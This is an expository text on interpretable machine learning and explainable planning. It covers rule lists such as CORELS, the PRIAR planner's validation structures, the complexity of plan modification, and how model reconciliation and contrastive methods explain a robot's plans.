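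The table's comparison is not entirely fair to CHADS₂, because the rule list was trained on patients from the same database as the test patients, whereas CHADS₂ was a fixed score calibrated on 1,733 people in Medicare, the US health insurance program mainly for older people. A fairer test would use patients from another country or insurer. The rule list's advantage over CART is more convincing, since both were trained on the same records.

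### Reading the risks correctly

Each percentage applies only to patients who matched none of the earlier rules. The 15.8 percent in rule 4 is the risk for people with a narrowed carotid artery who have not had a mini-stroke and have no recorded cerebrovascular disorder. Rules 2 and 3 have already removed the many people with narrowed arteries who do have such a history.

Suppose that, of 1,000 patients with a narrowed carotid artery, rule 2 applies to 300, rule 3 applies to 100 and the other 600 reach rule 4. If each group has the risk printed beside its rule, about 143, 24 and 95 of them will have strokes, a total of 262, or 26 percent. A doctor who took rule 4's 15.8 percent as the risk for all patients with a narrowed artery would underestimate it considerably. Similarly, the 4.6 percent in rule 6 applies only to patients aged 70 or younger who match none of the earlier rules.

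The list also has odd gaps. Rule 1 does not apply to a 58-year-old who is paralyzed on one side, so if the record shows none of the other conditions, rule 6 applies and gives a risk of 4.6 percent, among the lowest in the list. A doctor reading the list could easily notice this and would probably overrule the estimate.

The list separates most patients only by age. The widths of the intervals imply that about 7,000 of the roughly 10,000 patients used to build the list reached the last two rules, which differ only in whether the patient is over 70. About a third of the strokes occurred among these 7,000 patients. CHADS₂ would separate them further by blood pressure, diabetes and heart failure, though it predicts strokes less well overall.

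Like the San Diego tree, the list can't show what to treat. Its first three rules mostly describe people who have already had a stroke, or something close to one. The records come from insurance claims. If some claims for follow-up care were counted as new strokes, the risks at the top of the list would be too high.

### CORELS and the best possible list

Sampling can find a good list, but it can't show that no better one exists. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, presented a program called CORELS that can. It minimizes

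R = (share of cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than 1 percent of the cases.

CORELS also starts with a fixed collection of conditions. Even 122 conditions allow about 25 billion lists of five rules, but CORELS can rule out most of them without checking each one. Suppose that λ is 0.01, there are 1,000 cases, and the best list so far has three rules and 300 errors, so its R is 0.33. Another list begins with two rules that already misclassify 320 cases. Later rules can't correct those errors, because the cases never reach them. Every list that begins this way therefore has an R of at least 0.32 + 0.02 = 0.34, and CORELS can discard them all. When lists open with the same rules in different orders, it keeps only the best order it has found. When nothing is left to check, it has proved that its list is optimal.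 In the published tests, it generally found the best list within seconds and finished the proof within about ten minutes.

Their main example used records of 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida, to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years. In seven of ten rounds of cross-validation, CORELS found essentially this list:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict a new charge.
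2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offenses, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict none.

The lists were right 66.5 percent of the time, compared with 66.0 percent for COMPAS, a commercial risk score with a secret formula and a questionnaire of over 130 questions. Both wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. Angelino and colleagues suggest that age and criminal record may explain this, since the Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and to have more recorded crimes. Because the lists' rules are visible, people can at least argue about whether each rule is fair.

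This list also avoids the main pitfall of the stroke list, because its first three rules all give the same answer. Their order therefore doesn't matter, and each rule is a complete reason for its prediction.

The program settled on this model because no other list built from these conditions has a lower R on these records, as the proof of optimality shows. There is no comparable explanation for the CART tree or the stroke list. However, people chose the conditions, the value of λ and the objective, and the objective can suit the problem poorly. R treats a missed stroke and a false alarm as equally bad. Under that measure, the stroke list would shrink to its first rule, because only the first group has a risk above 50 percent and the list would predict no stroke for everyone else.

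An optimal list may also be only slightly better than one built by a quick method. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) notes that when researchers can compute the optimum, they often find that greedy methods reached it or came close.

### Rule lists since CORELS

Later researchers have tried to remove some of the choices that people make in advance. CORELS counts rules, so a rule with two tests counts the same as a rule with one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes newer exact methods that count every test instead. Letham and colleagues gave their program only four age thresholds, at 50, 60, 70 and 80, so it could not split patients at 67. In *Neural Rule Lists* (2025), Xu, Walter and Vreeken find the thresholds, the rules and their order together using gradient-based learning, the approach that trains neural networks.

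In the stroke list, rule 5 has a slightly higher risk than rule 4. Wang and Rudin's "falling rule lists" (2015) don't allow the risk to rise from one rule to the next, so the patients in most danger always come first. This restriction can make the list less accurate, because after a few rules there may be no suitable condition left. In *Falling Trees*, Babbar, Boner and colleagues (2026) therefore let the list branch where branching helps enough. Their trees had a lower average error than falling lists on 18 of 21 data sets, although the lists in this comparison could test only one attribute per rule. For heart disease, the error fell from 27 to 19 percent, but patients with the disease had to go through 3.5 questions on average instead of 1.9.

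No hospital is known to have used the stroke list, and no court is known to have used a list from CORELS. Angelino and colleagues did not recommend their examples for use, and warned that such models are only predictive and can't guide policy. Goessling and Kang came closer to practical use when they learned a list of up to ten rules from factory measurements to spot defective fuel pumps. The list showed engineers which measurements mattered most, mainly extreme values of the volume displaced at certain pressures.

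## The PRIAR planner: plans stored with an explanation of why they work

Kambhampati developed PRIAR as a doctoral student at the University of Maryland. With each plan, PRIAR stored a record that he called an "explanation of correctness", which it used to adapt old plans to new problems. He did not intend the record for human readers.

Most planners of the time began from scratch with every problem. *AI Planning*, a survey by Hendler, Tate and Drummond (1990), noted that a planner given the same problem twice did no better the second time. This wasted time, because the search for a plan can take very long even when the problem looks small. But a program can safely change an old plan only if it can determine which steps depend on which, and PRIAR's explanations recorded those dependencies.

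Kambhampati presented the work in two papers at the 1990 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. *A Theory of Plan Modification* describes how PRIAR changes a plan, and *Mapping and Retrieval During Plan Reuse* describes how it chooses the old plan to change. A third paper from that year, for one of the association's Spring Symposia, classifies strategies for modifying plans, and later authors cite it as early research on explaining plans. The fullest account is *A validation-structure-based theory of plan modification and reuse*, by Kambhampati and Hendler (1992).

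### Tasks, subtasks and the links between them

PRIAR is a hierarchical planner. It starts with broad tasks and uses a library of methods to break each one into smaller tasks. It stops when every remaining task is either an action the robot can carry out directly or a goal that is already true. Planning researchers call the latter a phantom goal because it needs no action of its own. The result is a tree with broad tasks at the top and actions at the bottom.

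Hendler and colleagues illustrate this kind of planning with someone who wants to paint a ceiling and a ladder. The first task breaks down into getting paint, getting the ladder and painting the ceiling. The second breaks down into getting paint and painting the ladder. At first the planner leaves the two sets of steps unordered relative to each other. But a freshly painted ladder is too wet to climb, so the planner adds a constraint that the ceiling must be painted first.

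To notice this conflict, a planner needs a record that the ladder must stay usable until the ceiling is done. Austin Tate's planner INTERPLAN introduced such records, called "goal structure", in 1975. Each one linked an effect of one action to a later action that needed it. Tate's next planner, NONLIN, kept a table of these links and used it to detect steps that would interfere with them. PRIAR's planner was a modified version of NONLIN, so it already recorded most of the information needed to explain why a plan works.

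A forerunner was the triangle table of STRIPS, an early-1970s planner for Shakey, a robot that pushed boxes between rooms. The table recorded how the steps of a plan depended on the state of the world. While Shakey carried out a plan, a companion program called PLANEX used this information to recover from simple failures. In a well-known film, the laboratory's founder, Charley Rosen, disrupts the boxes, and PLANEX gets the plan back on course. STRIPS could also store a successful plan and reuse it whole or in unbroken stretches, but it could not change a step in the middle.

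### What a validation is

PRIAR's explanations consist of links that Kambhampati called validations. A validation has four parts:

(E, s, C, d)

Here s is the source step, E is one of its effects, d is the destination step, and C is a condition of d that E satisfies. The starting situation counts as a step with effects but no conditions, and the goal counts as a step with conditions but no effects. A plan's validations together form its validation structure.

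Kambhampati's examples come from the blocks world, a standard test problem in which a robot moves one block at a time and can move a block only if it is clear, meaning nothing is on top of it. Suppose blocks A, B and C are on a table and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The plan is to put B on C and then A on B. One of its validations is (B is on C, "put B on C", B is on C, goal).

Even this small plan has twelve validations that connect it to the starting situation or the goal. Two supply the goals. Four record that a block is clear, and two of these are for B, which must be clear both when the robot moves it and when the robot puts A on it. Another four record that an object is a block, and the last two record where A and B stand before they move.

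A validation holds if s comes before d, E is an effect of s, and no step that might come between them makes C false. The last condition covers every step that might come between them because a plan may leave some steps unordered. In *Explanation Based Generalization of Partially Ordered Plans*, Kambhampati and Kedar (1991) use a plan that puts A on B and C on D, in either order. The plan's eight validations prove that both orders work. This saves a lot of checking for larger plans, since ten unordered steps allow more than 3.6 million orders. The program can construct the proof in time that grows with the cube of the number of steps.

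Kambhampati and Kedar used such proofs to turn a plan for particular blocks into a general one. The full proof includes the restriction that a block receiving another one can't be a block that the plan also has to move. If the plan's two moves are "put A on B" and "put B on C", for example, it fails when A goes first, because B is then no longer clear. A program that studied only one order of the moves might miss this restriction and conclude that the plan works for any blocks that are clear and on the table. A plan can have more than one proof, because several earlier steps could supply the same condition, but their program records only one of those steps.

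### Faults and repairs

Kambhampati distinguished three kinds of fault that can arise in a plan's validations when PRIAR applies an old plan to a new problem. A validation is *failing* if its source no longer supplies the effect or if another step may undo that effect. A validation is *missing* if a goal or a condition of some step has nothing to support it. A validation is *unnecessary* if it no longer contributes to any goal.

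Suppose the goal of the three-block plan changes from A on B to A on a fourth block, D. The validation for "A is on B" is now unnecessary, and the plan lacks one for "A is on D". If D starts on top of A, the validation for "A is clear" also fails.

To find out how far a fault spreads, PRIAR keeps three sets of notes on every task in the tree:

- The *e-conditions* are validations that lead from steps within the task to steps outside it. They show what the rest of the plan gets from the task.
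- The *e-preconditions* lead the other way, from steps outside the task to steps within it.
- The *p-conditions* connect two steps outside the task, but have to survive while the task is under way.

PRIAR repairs a missing validation by adding a task to achieve the unsupported condition. If a validation is unnecessary, PRIAR deletes it and then removes any tasks that have no e-conditions left. Removing a task makes its e-preconditions unnecessary too, so the pruning can continue backward through the plan.

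When a validation fails, PRIAR first checks whether another fact from the same source can support the condition. For example, if a step needs a number greater than 7 and the starting value has changed from 10 to 8, the new value still works. If PRIAR finds no such fact, it adds a task to restore an ordinary precondition, or turns a phantom goal, which previously needed no action, back into a real task.

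The planner can check a third type of condition, the filter condition, but can't bring it about. For example, a method may require that an object be a block. If the object turns out to be a pyramid, no action in the domain model will change it into a block. The requirement came from an earlier decision to use a method meant for blocks, so PRIAR has to undo that decision. It finds the task where the method first introduced the requirement, discards everything below that task, and leaves the planner to choose another method.

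### From three blocks to four

In Kambhampati's main example from 1990, PRIAR adapts the three-block plan to four blocks, I, J, K and L. I, K and L start on the table, and J starts on L. The goal is a tower of L, K, J and I, from top to bottom.

PRIAR matches A with L, B with K and C with J, which turns the old plan into "put K on J, then put L on K". Comparing the two problems reveals two faults. The old plan relied on A being clear from the start, but its counterpart L has J on top of it, so the validation for that condition fails. The new problem also requires J to be on I, and nothing in the old plan achieves this. C was also on the table, while J is not, but this difference needs no repair because the old plan never moved C and none of its validations depend on where C was.

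PRIAR therefore keeps both old steps and adds two tasks, "clear L" and "get J onto I". It passes this incomplete plan to the planner, which can clear L by moving J to the table, to K or to I. PRIAR ranks such options by how much they are likely to disturb the existing validations, and here it recommends I. That single move also gets J onto I, so the second task needs no action of its own. The finished plan is:

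1. Put J on I.
2. Put K on J.
3. Put L on K.

### "Why is this step here?"

The finished plan has these validations, leaving out those that record which objects are blocks and where each one stood before its move:

| Supplied by | Fact | Needed by |
|---|---|---|
| Starting situation | J and I are clear | Put J on I |
| Starting situation | K and J are clear | Put K on J |
| Starting situation | K is clear | Put L on K |
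| Put J on I | L is clear | Put L on K |
| Put J on I | J is on I | Goal |
| Put K on J | K is on J | Goal |
| Put L on K | L is on K | Goal |

The e-conditions of the first step show why the robot starts with J. The robot has to uncover L so that it can move L later, and the goal requires J to be on I. The e-preconditions show that the step depends on J and I being clear. The p-conditions show what a step must leave alone. For example, while the robot puts K on J, J has to stay on I and L has to stay clear.

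MYCIN's WHY command gave a similar kind of answer by showing the goal that a question served. MYCIN's designers wrote that command for doctors, whereas Kambhampati's papers treat the e-conditions as data for a program that edits plans. However, the 1992 article prints a log in which PRIAR reports each fault and repair in terms a programmer could follow. Much later, Kambhampati and others took up the separate problem of explaining a plan to someone who expected a different one.

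### A pyramid in place of a block

The log comes from a harder example. The old plan builds a tower of six blocks in five moves: E onto F, D onto E, C onto D, B onto C and A onto B. The new problem has only five objects, which PRIAR matches to the first five blocks. The goal is a tower with L at the top and below it P, O, M and N, in that order.

| Difference in the new problem | PRIAR's repair |
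|---|---|
| There is no counterpart to F, so N needs nothing under it | Remove the move that put E onto F |
| M is already on N | Remove the move that put D onto E |
| L is a pyramid | Discard the method for moving L and choose another |
| O is on P instead of the table | Plan the move of O again from its new position |
| P is not clear, because O is on it | Make "clear P" a real task |

The second row shows an opportunity rather than a fault, since the old plan would have worked to achieve something that is already true. PRIAR looks for such opportunities and shortens the plan. In the third row, the planner switches to a method for putting a pyramid on a block. That method does not require L to be clear, because nothing can stand on a pyramid, so PRIAR also removes the validation that used to supply this condition. In the last row, the new task again needs no action of its own, because moving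 O onto M uncovers P. The resulting plan has three moves: O onto M, P onto O and L onto P.

PRIAR's pruning is overly cautious. Kambhampati and Hendler give the example of a plan for someone who wants to catch a flight and read a newspaper, in which the person buys the paper at the airport. If the flight is no longer necessary, buying the paper somewhere closer would be better, but PRIAR would keep the trip to the airport because it still has one useful effect.

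### Choosing which plan to reuse

The validation structure also helps PRIAR choose which old plan to reuse. For the four-block problem, Kambhampati compares four candidates. Two use the three-block plan but match its blocks to the new ones differently. The third is a plan for a problem in which B was already on C, and the fourth is a plan in which A was a pyramid.

PRIAR first counts the goals of the new problem that each candidate would leave unsupported, and all four leave one. It breaks the tie by counting the failures that would take a lot of work to repair, such as failing filter conditions. Three candidates have one such failure each. The three-block plan with A matched to L has none, so PRIAR chooses it. The method requires no knowledge of what the new plan will look like, but it can overestimate the work a candidate needs because it counts some failures in parts of the old plan that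 PRIAR would later remove.

### How much time reuse saved

Kambhampati tested PRIAR by solving blocks-world problems twice, once from scratch and once from an old plan. Kambhampati reports savings of 30 to 98 percent of planning time, or speedups of 1.5 to 50 times. The introduction to the same paper gives the range as 20 to 98 percent. A speedup of 1.5 means a saving of a third, so 30 percent fits the other figures better. The 1992 article describes about 80 sets of trials with an average saving of 79 percent. Some of its results, in seconds, are:

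| Blocks in the new problem | Blocks in the old plan | From scratch | With reuse | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 39% |
| 7 | 5 | 38.6 | 11.1 | 71% |
| 9 | 10 | 184.6 | 6.5 | 96% |
| 12 | 3 | 1,758.6 | 77.1 | 95% |
| 12 | 10 | 1,758.6 | 21.2 | 98% |

The speedup in the last row works out to 83, above the stated maximum of 50. The stated figure probably comes from rounding, since a saving of 98 percent gives a speedup of 50 and the actual saving was 98.8 percent.

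In the row above it, the old plan could contribute only two moves to a twelve-block problem, and the planner still broke down 40 tasks, compared with 44 from scratch. Yet the time fell by 95 percent. Skipping four tasks can hardly account for this, so much of the gain may have come from the way PRIAR ranks the planner's options when it fills the gaps in a plan. These trials didn't isolate the effect of the ranking, because they compared full reuse only with planning from scratch.

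The test times also exclude searching a library for an old plan to reuse. The experimenters gave PRIAR the old plan, as the longer 1992 version of Nebel and Koehler's *Plan Modification versus Plan Generation* points out. Kambhampati and Hendler report similar improvements in a second domain, where PRIAR planned machining operations for simple mechanical parts.

### The cost of changing as little as possible

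Kambhampati and Hendler wanted PRIAR to be "conservative", meaning that it should keep as much of the old plan as possible, and they expected this to make planning faster. Nebel and Koehler (1993) proved that it can make planning slower. They studied simple plans with steps in a fixed order and asked whether a new problem has a solution that keeps at least k steps of the old plan. In general, this question is as hard as planning itself. For some types of problem it is harder, because planning from scratch takes polynomial time while keeping the most steps is NP-complete.

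A story about a hotel illustrates the idea behind their proof. The hotel's buffet offers a hot and a cold version of each of 20 courses. The old plan is to clear away all 40 dishes and then open the doors for a dance. Then the event changes to a dinner, where the hotel must serve at least one version of every course and at least one dish that each guest likes. Planning the dinner from scratch is easy because the hotel can leave all the dishes out, open the doors and serve everything.

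Suppose the hotel wants to keep as many of its old steps as possible. It can keep at most 20 of the 40 clearing steps, because one version of each course has to stay. To keep all 20, it must choose one version of every course so that each guest has at least one dish they like. There are about a million ways to choose, and each extra course doubles the number. This problem is equivalent to satisfiability, a standard NP-complete problem. Nebel and Koehler also showed that the difficulty remains when the starting situation is unchanged and the new problem differs from the old one by a single goal.

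PRIAR takes polynomial time to decide which parts of an old plan to keep, so it can't always find the largest reusable part unless some widely held assumptions about computational complexity are wrong. Nebel and Koehler concluded that PRIAR only uses the old plan as a good place to start searching and does not really solve the problem of minimal modification.

Kambhampati and Hendler had in effect already replied about speed in their 1992 article. They accepted that reuse is no better than planning from scratch in the worst case, but argued that it helps on average. If every planning decision has b options and a solution is d decisions away, a full search covers about bᵈ possibilities. If an old plan leaves only d′ decisions to make, the search shrinks by a factor of b^(d − d′). With three options per decision, going from ten decisions to four makes the search 729 times smaller. They noted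 that this advantage can disappear if the new steps conflict with the old ones and force the planner to reconsider everything, or if a different solution is quicker to find from scratch.

Nebel and Koehler agreed that the experiments were not designed to explore worst cases and did not contradict their theorems. But they mentioned that SPA, a similar system by Hanks and Weld, saved less on blocks-world problems. When the old plan was not close enough to the new problem, SPA could take longer than planning from scratch. An argument about averages depends on which problems come up, and Kambhampati and Hendler admitted they did not know how changes are distributed in practice.

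The average-case reply is a reasonable defense of PRIAR's speed, but it doesn't show that PRIAR changes plans as little as possible. Kambhampati and Hendler established a weaker claim, that PRIAR doesn't throw away any part of the plan that is still useful. This is probably enough for a program that just needs a plan quickly. A factory that has already ordered tools for the old plan might want the smallest possible change. Nebel and Koehler thought minimal modification made sense only in situations like this, where abandoning planned steps has a cost.

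### Better plans and wrong models

The validation structure shows why a plan should work, but not why it is better than another. In the four-block example, the robot could move J to the table before putting it on I. This longer plan has an equally consistent validation structure, because the first move uncovers L and the second gets J onto I, so both have a purpose. The validations therefore don't explain why the robot did not use the longer plan. PRIAR doesn't store the reason elsewhere either, because it saves the finished tree of tasks without the alternatives that the planner explored and rejected.

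Kambhampati acknowledged this limit and a more serious one. The validations prove that a plan is correct according to the planner's own domain model. If that model is wrong or incomplete, a plan can fail even if its proof is flawless. Kambhampati and Hendler give the example of a greasy block that keeps slipping from a robot's fingers. PRIAR can adapt the plan after the block is dropped. But if the model doesn't include grease, PRIAR may produce another plan to pick up the block and a complete explanation of why that plan should work.

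Two other planners of the period, CHEF and GORDIUS, tested plans in a simulator to catch such errors. Kristian Hammond's CHEF stored old plans without a record of their internal dependencies and adapted them with domain-specific rules. These rules could produce plans that were incorrect even according to CHEF's own knowledge, so it ran each new plan through a causal simulation and repaired whatever failed. Reid Simmons's GORDIUS generated a plan with rules of thumb, simulated it, and used the results to debug it. In both systems, the explanation of why a plan worked or failed came from the simulator's model, which was separate from the planner's and more detailed.

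A simulator that included friction could reveal the problem with the greasy block, which PRIAR's check would miss. But simulation took a lot of computation, and many domains had no simulator. Kambhampati and Hendler therefore suggested that PRIAR first make the plan correct according to the planner's own model, and that a simulator then test it. This would catch more errors, but the simulator is also a model, and it would miss the same problem if its designers had left out the effect of grease.

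## A robot's plan explained to a person who expects something else

PRIAR's validation structure shows that a plan is correct according to the planner's own domain model. In 2017 Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues criticized this kind of explanation, citing Kambhampati's own 1990 work as one example. They called it a "soliloquy" because it justifies a plan using a model that the listener may not share. They accepted that it could help an expert who is debugging the planner and knows the model well, but thought it "wholly inadequate" in most realistic situations.

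The idea that an explanation should depend on the listener predates the 2017 paper. Some researchers on expert systems already wanted a program to work out what the user did and didn't know before it answered (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, 2020). The 2017 paper added a precise definition of such an explanation for plans and a way to compute it.

### One missing precondition

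The paper's example is Fetch, the block-carrying robot described earlier, which has to tuck its arm and lower its body before it moves. Its four-step plan does both with a single action, "tuck", because the body has to come down for the arm to rest on the base. A separate action, "crouch", lowers only the body.

A woman supervising the robot believes that it can move in any posture and that tucking affects only the arm. In her model, the robot only needs to pick up the block, move and put the block down, so tucking the arm looks like a waste of time.

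A list of the plan's validations would be a poor answer to her. It would include the fact she is missing, that the robot can move only with its arm tucked, but also links she never doubted, such as that the robot must hold the block before putting it down. The validation structure has no record of her beliefs, so the planner can't use it to pick out the link she doesn't know about. She also accepts that the plan would work, but she thinks a shorter one would work too, and the validations don't show how the two compare.

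Sometimes the list of validations would leave out the crucial fact. Suppose a delivery robot takes a long ramp because it is too heavy for the elevator, and its supervisor doesn't know about the weight limit. The validations cover only the steps in the plan, so they include the ramp but not the elevator or its weight limit.

Chakraborti and colleagues propose correcting only the beliefs that cause the disagreement. For Fetch, the supervisor only needs to be told that moving requires a tucked arm. Once she adds this precondition to her model, her three-step plan fails, and tucking the arm is the only action that can repair it. The best plan in her corrected model has four steps, like the robot's. She still doesn't know that the body must be lowered, but she no longer has a reason to prefer another plan.

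### Four kinds of correction

Chakraborti and colleagues named this process *model reconciliation*. Let π be the robot's plan and M the listener's model after the explanation. If C(π, M) is the cost of the plan according to M, and C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in M, then the explanation is complete when

C(π, M) = C*(M)

If every action costs 1, the robot's plan costs 4 in the supervisor's original model, where the cheapest plan costs 3. After the correction, the cheapest plan also costs 4.

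Her original model differs from the robot's in three facts: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a lowered body, and tucking lowers the body. The paper defines four explanations that a robot could give her:

| Explanation | Contents | Facts for Fetch |
|---|---|---|
| Model patch | Every difference between the two models | 3 |
| Plan patch | Every difference about actions in the plan | 3 |
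| Minimally complete | The fewest corrections that make the plan optimal | 1 |
| Minimally monotonic | The fewest corrections that make the plan optimal and keep it so, whatever else the listener learns about the robot's model | 2 |

Here the plan patch is as long as the model patch because all three differences concern moving or tucking. For the delivery robot, the plan patch would leave out the elevator's weight limit, so it wouldn't be complete.

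A minimally complete explanation can stop working when the person learns more about the robot. Suppose the supervisor later reads in the manual that moving also requires a lowered body. She still doesn't know that tucking lowers it, so she thinks the four-step plan will fail and expects the robot to crouch as well. A monotonic explanation avoids this by including both facts from the start. The best plan in her model then has four steps, and learning the remaining difference between her model and the robot's can't change that.

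Oddly, these two facts do not include the one in the minimally complete explanation. From a second monotonic explanation of the same length, she learns that moving requires a tucked arm and that tucking lowers the body. Although the definition treats the two monotonic explanations as equally good, the second seems better for a person because it explains why the robot tucks its arm when crouching would also lower the body.

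### Searching for the smallest correction

To find a minimally complete explanation, the program represents each model as a set of small facts, such as "moving has the precondition that the arm is tucked". It starts from the listener's model. Each step makes one correction, either adding a fact from the robot's model or removing one that the robot's model doesn't contain. The program tries single corrections first, then pairs, and so on, until it reaches a model in which the robot's plan is optimal.

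If two models differ in n facts, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of corrections, or 1,024 for ten differences. For each combination it tests, the program must solve a new planning problem to find the best plan. To save time, it first tries corrections to actions that appear in the robot's plan or in the plan that currently looks best, because corrections to other actions can't change how those two plans compare.

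The search for a monotonic explanation runs in the opposite direction, starting from the robot's model and looking for the largest set of facts that the listener can safely remain wrong about. If a set of errors makes the plan look bad, every larger set that includes it is also unsafe, so the program can skip those sets. In four blocks-world problems with ten model differences each, this reduced the number of models to search from 1,024 to between 32 and 128.

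A faster, approximate method checks the robot's plan without computing the lowest-cost plan. It checks that the robot's plan works in the corrected model, and that the correction has either lowered the plan's cost or made the listener's expected plan fail. It also checks that each step supplies something that a later step or the goal requires, much as a validation does. These checks can expose a pointless step, but they can't rule out a lower-cost plan.

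Chakraborti and colleagues tested the exact methods on four problems in each of three standard domains. They created the listener's model by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the robot's model.

| Domain | Differences | Minimally complete | Minimally monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 10 | 2–3 facts | 3–5 facts |
| Rover | 10 | 1–2 facts | 1–2 facts |
| Logistics | 5 | 4–5 facts | 4–5 facts |

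In the blocks world, revealing two or three facts out of ten was enough. In the logistics domain, the program had to reveal nearly everything, so the method did little to shorten the explanation. Real misunderstandings are also unlikely to be random, since someone who doesn't realize that Fetch can topple will probably be wrong about several related facts at once.

The search can be very slow. For one blocks-world problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences, 109 with five, 600 with seven and about 6,850, or nearly two hours, with ten. On average, each extra difference multiplied the time by about 2.3, which is roughly what we would expect, since each one doubles the number of possible combinations. But times varied a lot between problems, and another problem with ten differences took only 48 seconds.

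### Tests with people

In 2018 Chakraborti and colleagues tested model reconciliation with people in a simulated search of a damaged building. A robot inside the building and a commander outside had different maps of where rubble blocked the way.

In the first study, 22 participants played the robot. Each had to explain 12 routes by marking corrections on a teammate's map. The researchers asked 12 participants to show that each route was possible and the best available, and they mostly gave every difference between the maps. The researchers asked the other 10 to do the same with as little information as possible, and they mostly gave minimally complete explanations.

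People can evidently produce such explanations when asked to be brief. The study is weaker evidence that they naturally explain plans by correcting the listener's model, because participants were told to annotate a map. Many also added written comments, and participants agreed more strongly that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some participants compared the cost of the route with that of particular alternatives.

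In the second study, 27 participants played the commander in a game with twelve maps. The robot proposed a route, and the participant had to judge whether it was the best one or merely a workable one. Participants gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for an explanation. They could also skip a map. The instructions included a 400-point penalty for accepting an impossible route, although the game contained no impossible routes.

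Most participants who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly, whether they received a model patch, a plan patch or a minimally complete explanation. Most also found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. The study shows that people can use model corrections, but it does not show that these work better than a PRIAR-style account of how the steps depend on each other, because no group received one.

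Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was already the best on their own map. The researchers attributed this partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and partly to the effort of comparing routes. The definition of a complete explanation doesn't account for that effort, because it assumes that listeners can find the best plan in their own model as reliably as a planner can.

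A robot can also avoid having to explain itself by doing what the person expects, which is called explicable planning. In the second study, the robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and took 2.5 corrections to explain. Routes that looked best on the commander's map needed no corrections but had a cost of 16. A compromise had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction.

### "Why not this other plan?"

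In *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions*, Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni (2018) doubted that people could understand explanations by model reconciliation when the model is complex. For example, a person may know every rule of a large delivery problem and still not be able to tell which plan is best. Their program XAI-Plan instead lets the user change a step and see what happens.

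In the paper's example, two packages must go from A, one to B and the other to C. The original plan uses two trucks and takes 62 units of time. Suppose a dispatcher wants to keep one truck in reserve. She selects the step that loads the first package into truck 2 and asks for that package to go into truck 1 with the other one.

XAI-Plan can handle this request in several ways. If it replans from the start and requires only that the first package go into truck 1, it swaps the two packages and still uses both trucks. If it keeps the steps before the change and replans from there, one truck makes both deliveries and finishes after 104 units. The dispatcher now knows that keeping a truck in reserve would add 42 units to the delivery time.

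But keeping the earlier steps can make an alternative look worse than it is. In a variant of the problem, one driver has to walk for 60 units to reach the trucks. The new plan still includes the wait for this driver, although the other driver could make both deliveries. Planning separately for the parts before and after the change removes the delay.

In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) collected 168 questions from 15 people about plans in three scenarios. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, and 151 fitted one of seven templates of the form "why A rather than B?". The most common template, with 75 questions, was why the plan includes an action rather than leaving it out. PRIAR's validations give one answer to this question by showing what each step contributes. A soliloquy may therefore be more useful than the 2017 criticism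 suggests, at least for listeners who share the planner's model.

Their program turns a question into a constraint, such as "do not use this action" or "do this before that". It then plans again with the same planner and shows the new plan beside the old one. The user can then question the new plan. In one set of tests, the planner failed to find a plan within the time limit for 86 of 840 constraints. Some constraints led to better plans than the original, and in those cases the right answer to "why not B?" was that the planner had missed a better option.

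Twenty volunteers then used the program to understand a plan for a warehouse. For ten, it highlighted the differences between the plans and their costs, and for the other ten it only displayed the plans side by side. Median satisfaction was 4.0 in the first group and 3.0 in the second, on a five-point scale. The paper is inconsistent about which end of the scale is positive, but it interprets 4 as "somewhat agree" and 3 as neutral. Both groups could ask contrastive questions, so the result supports the highlighting rather than contrastive explanation itself. Some participants still wanted the program to show the logic behind a particular action.

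If the supervisor asked why Fetch tucks its arm, a contrastive program would forbid tucking and look for another plan. None exists, so at best the program could show her that tucking is necessary, but not why. Model reconciliation gives her the reason, but only if the robot has an accurate model of her beliefs.

The two approaches can work together. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes a version in which the listener names the plans she expected, and the program searches for the fewest corrections that make the robot's plan at least as good as those. This can take fewer corrections than a complete explanation, which must make the plan at least as good as every alternative.

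### When the robot doesn't know what the listener believes

The most serious objection to model reconciliation is that a robot rarely has a model of its listener. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that the robot would have to learn this model, but their algorithms assumed that it was already available and in the same format as the robot's own. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026), Besch, Mai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic for robots that assist people with disabilities, because having to describe everything they believe about the robot would burden these users.

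Sreedharan and colleagues reply that the robot can work with an incomplete model. In one example, the robot is unsure about four of the commander's beliefs, so she might have any of 2⁴ = 16 models. The program looks for a single explanation that works for all of them, and it has to check only the two most extreme. In the strictest model, every uncertain precondition applies and no uncertain benefit does. In the most permissive, it is the other way around. If the plan works in the strictest model, it works in all sixteen. If no other plan is better in the most permissive model, none is better in any of the others.

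An explanation that suits sixteen possible listeners will probably tell the actual listener, the commander, some things she already knows, which could annoy her. The robot can therefore ask what she knows before it explains. If she knows that a certain path has collapsed, for example, the robot may not need to explain anything.

Besch and colleagues avoid building a full model of the listener by starting from the question itself. Someone who asks why a wheelchair-mounted robot can't grasp the "greenish cup" presumably thinks that the robot has detected it. A language model matches the question against the robot's records in four steps:

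1. Does the robot's database include this kind of object?
2. Is the action possible after all?
3. Has the robot located the object in the room?
4. Is a missing precondition blocking the action?

If the robot has located the object but the action is neither possible nor blocked, the system tells the user that the robot has no training for that action.

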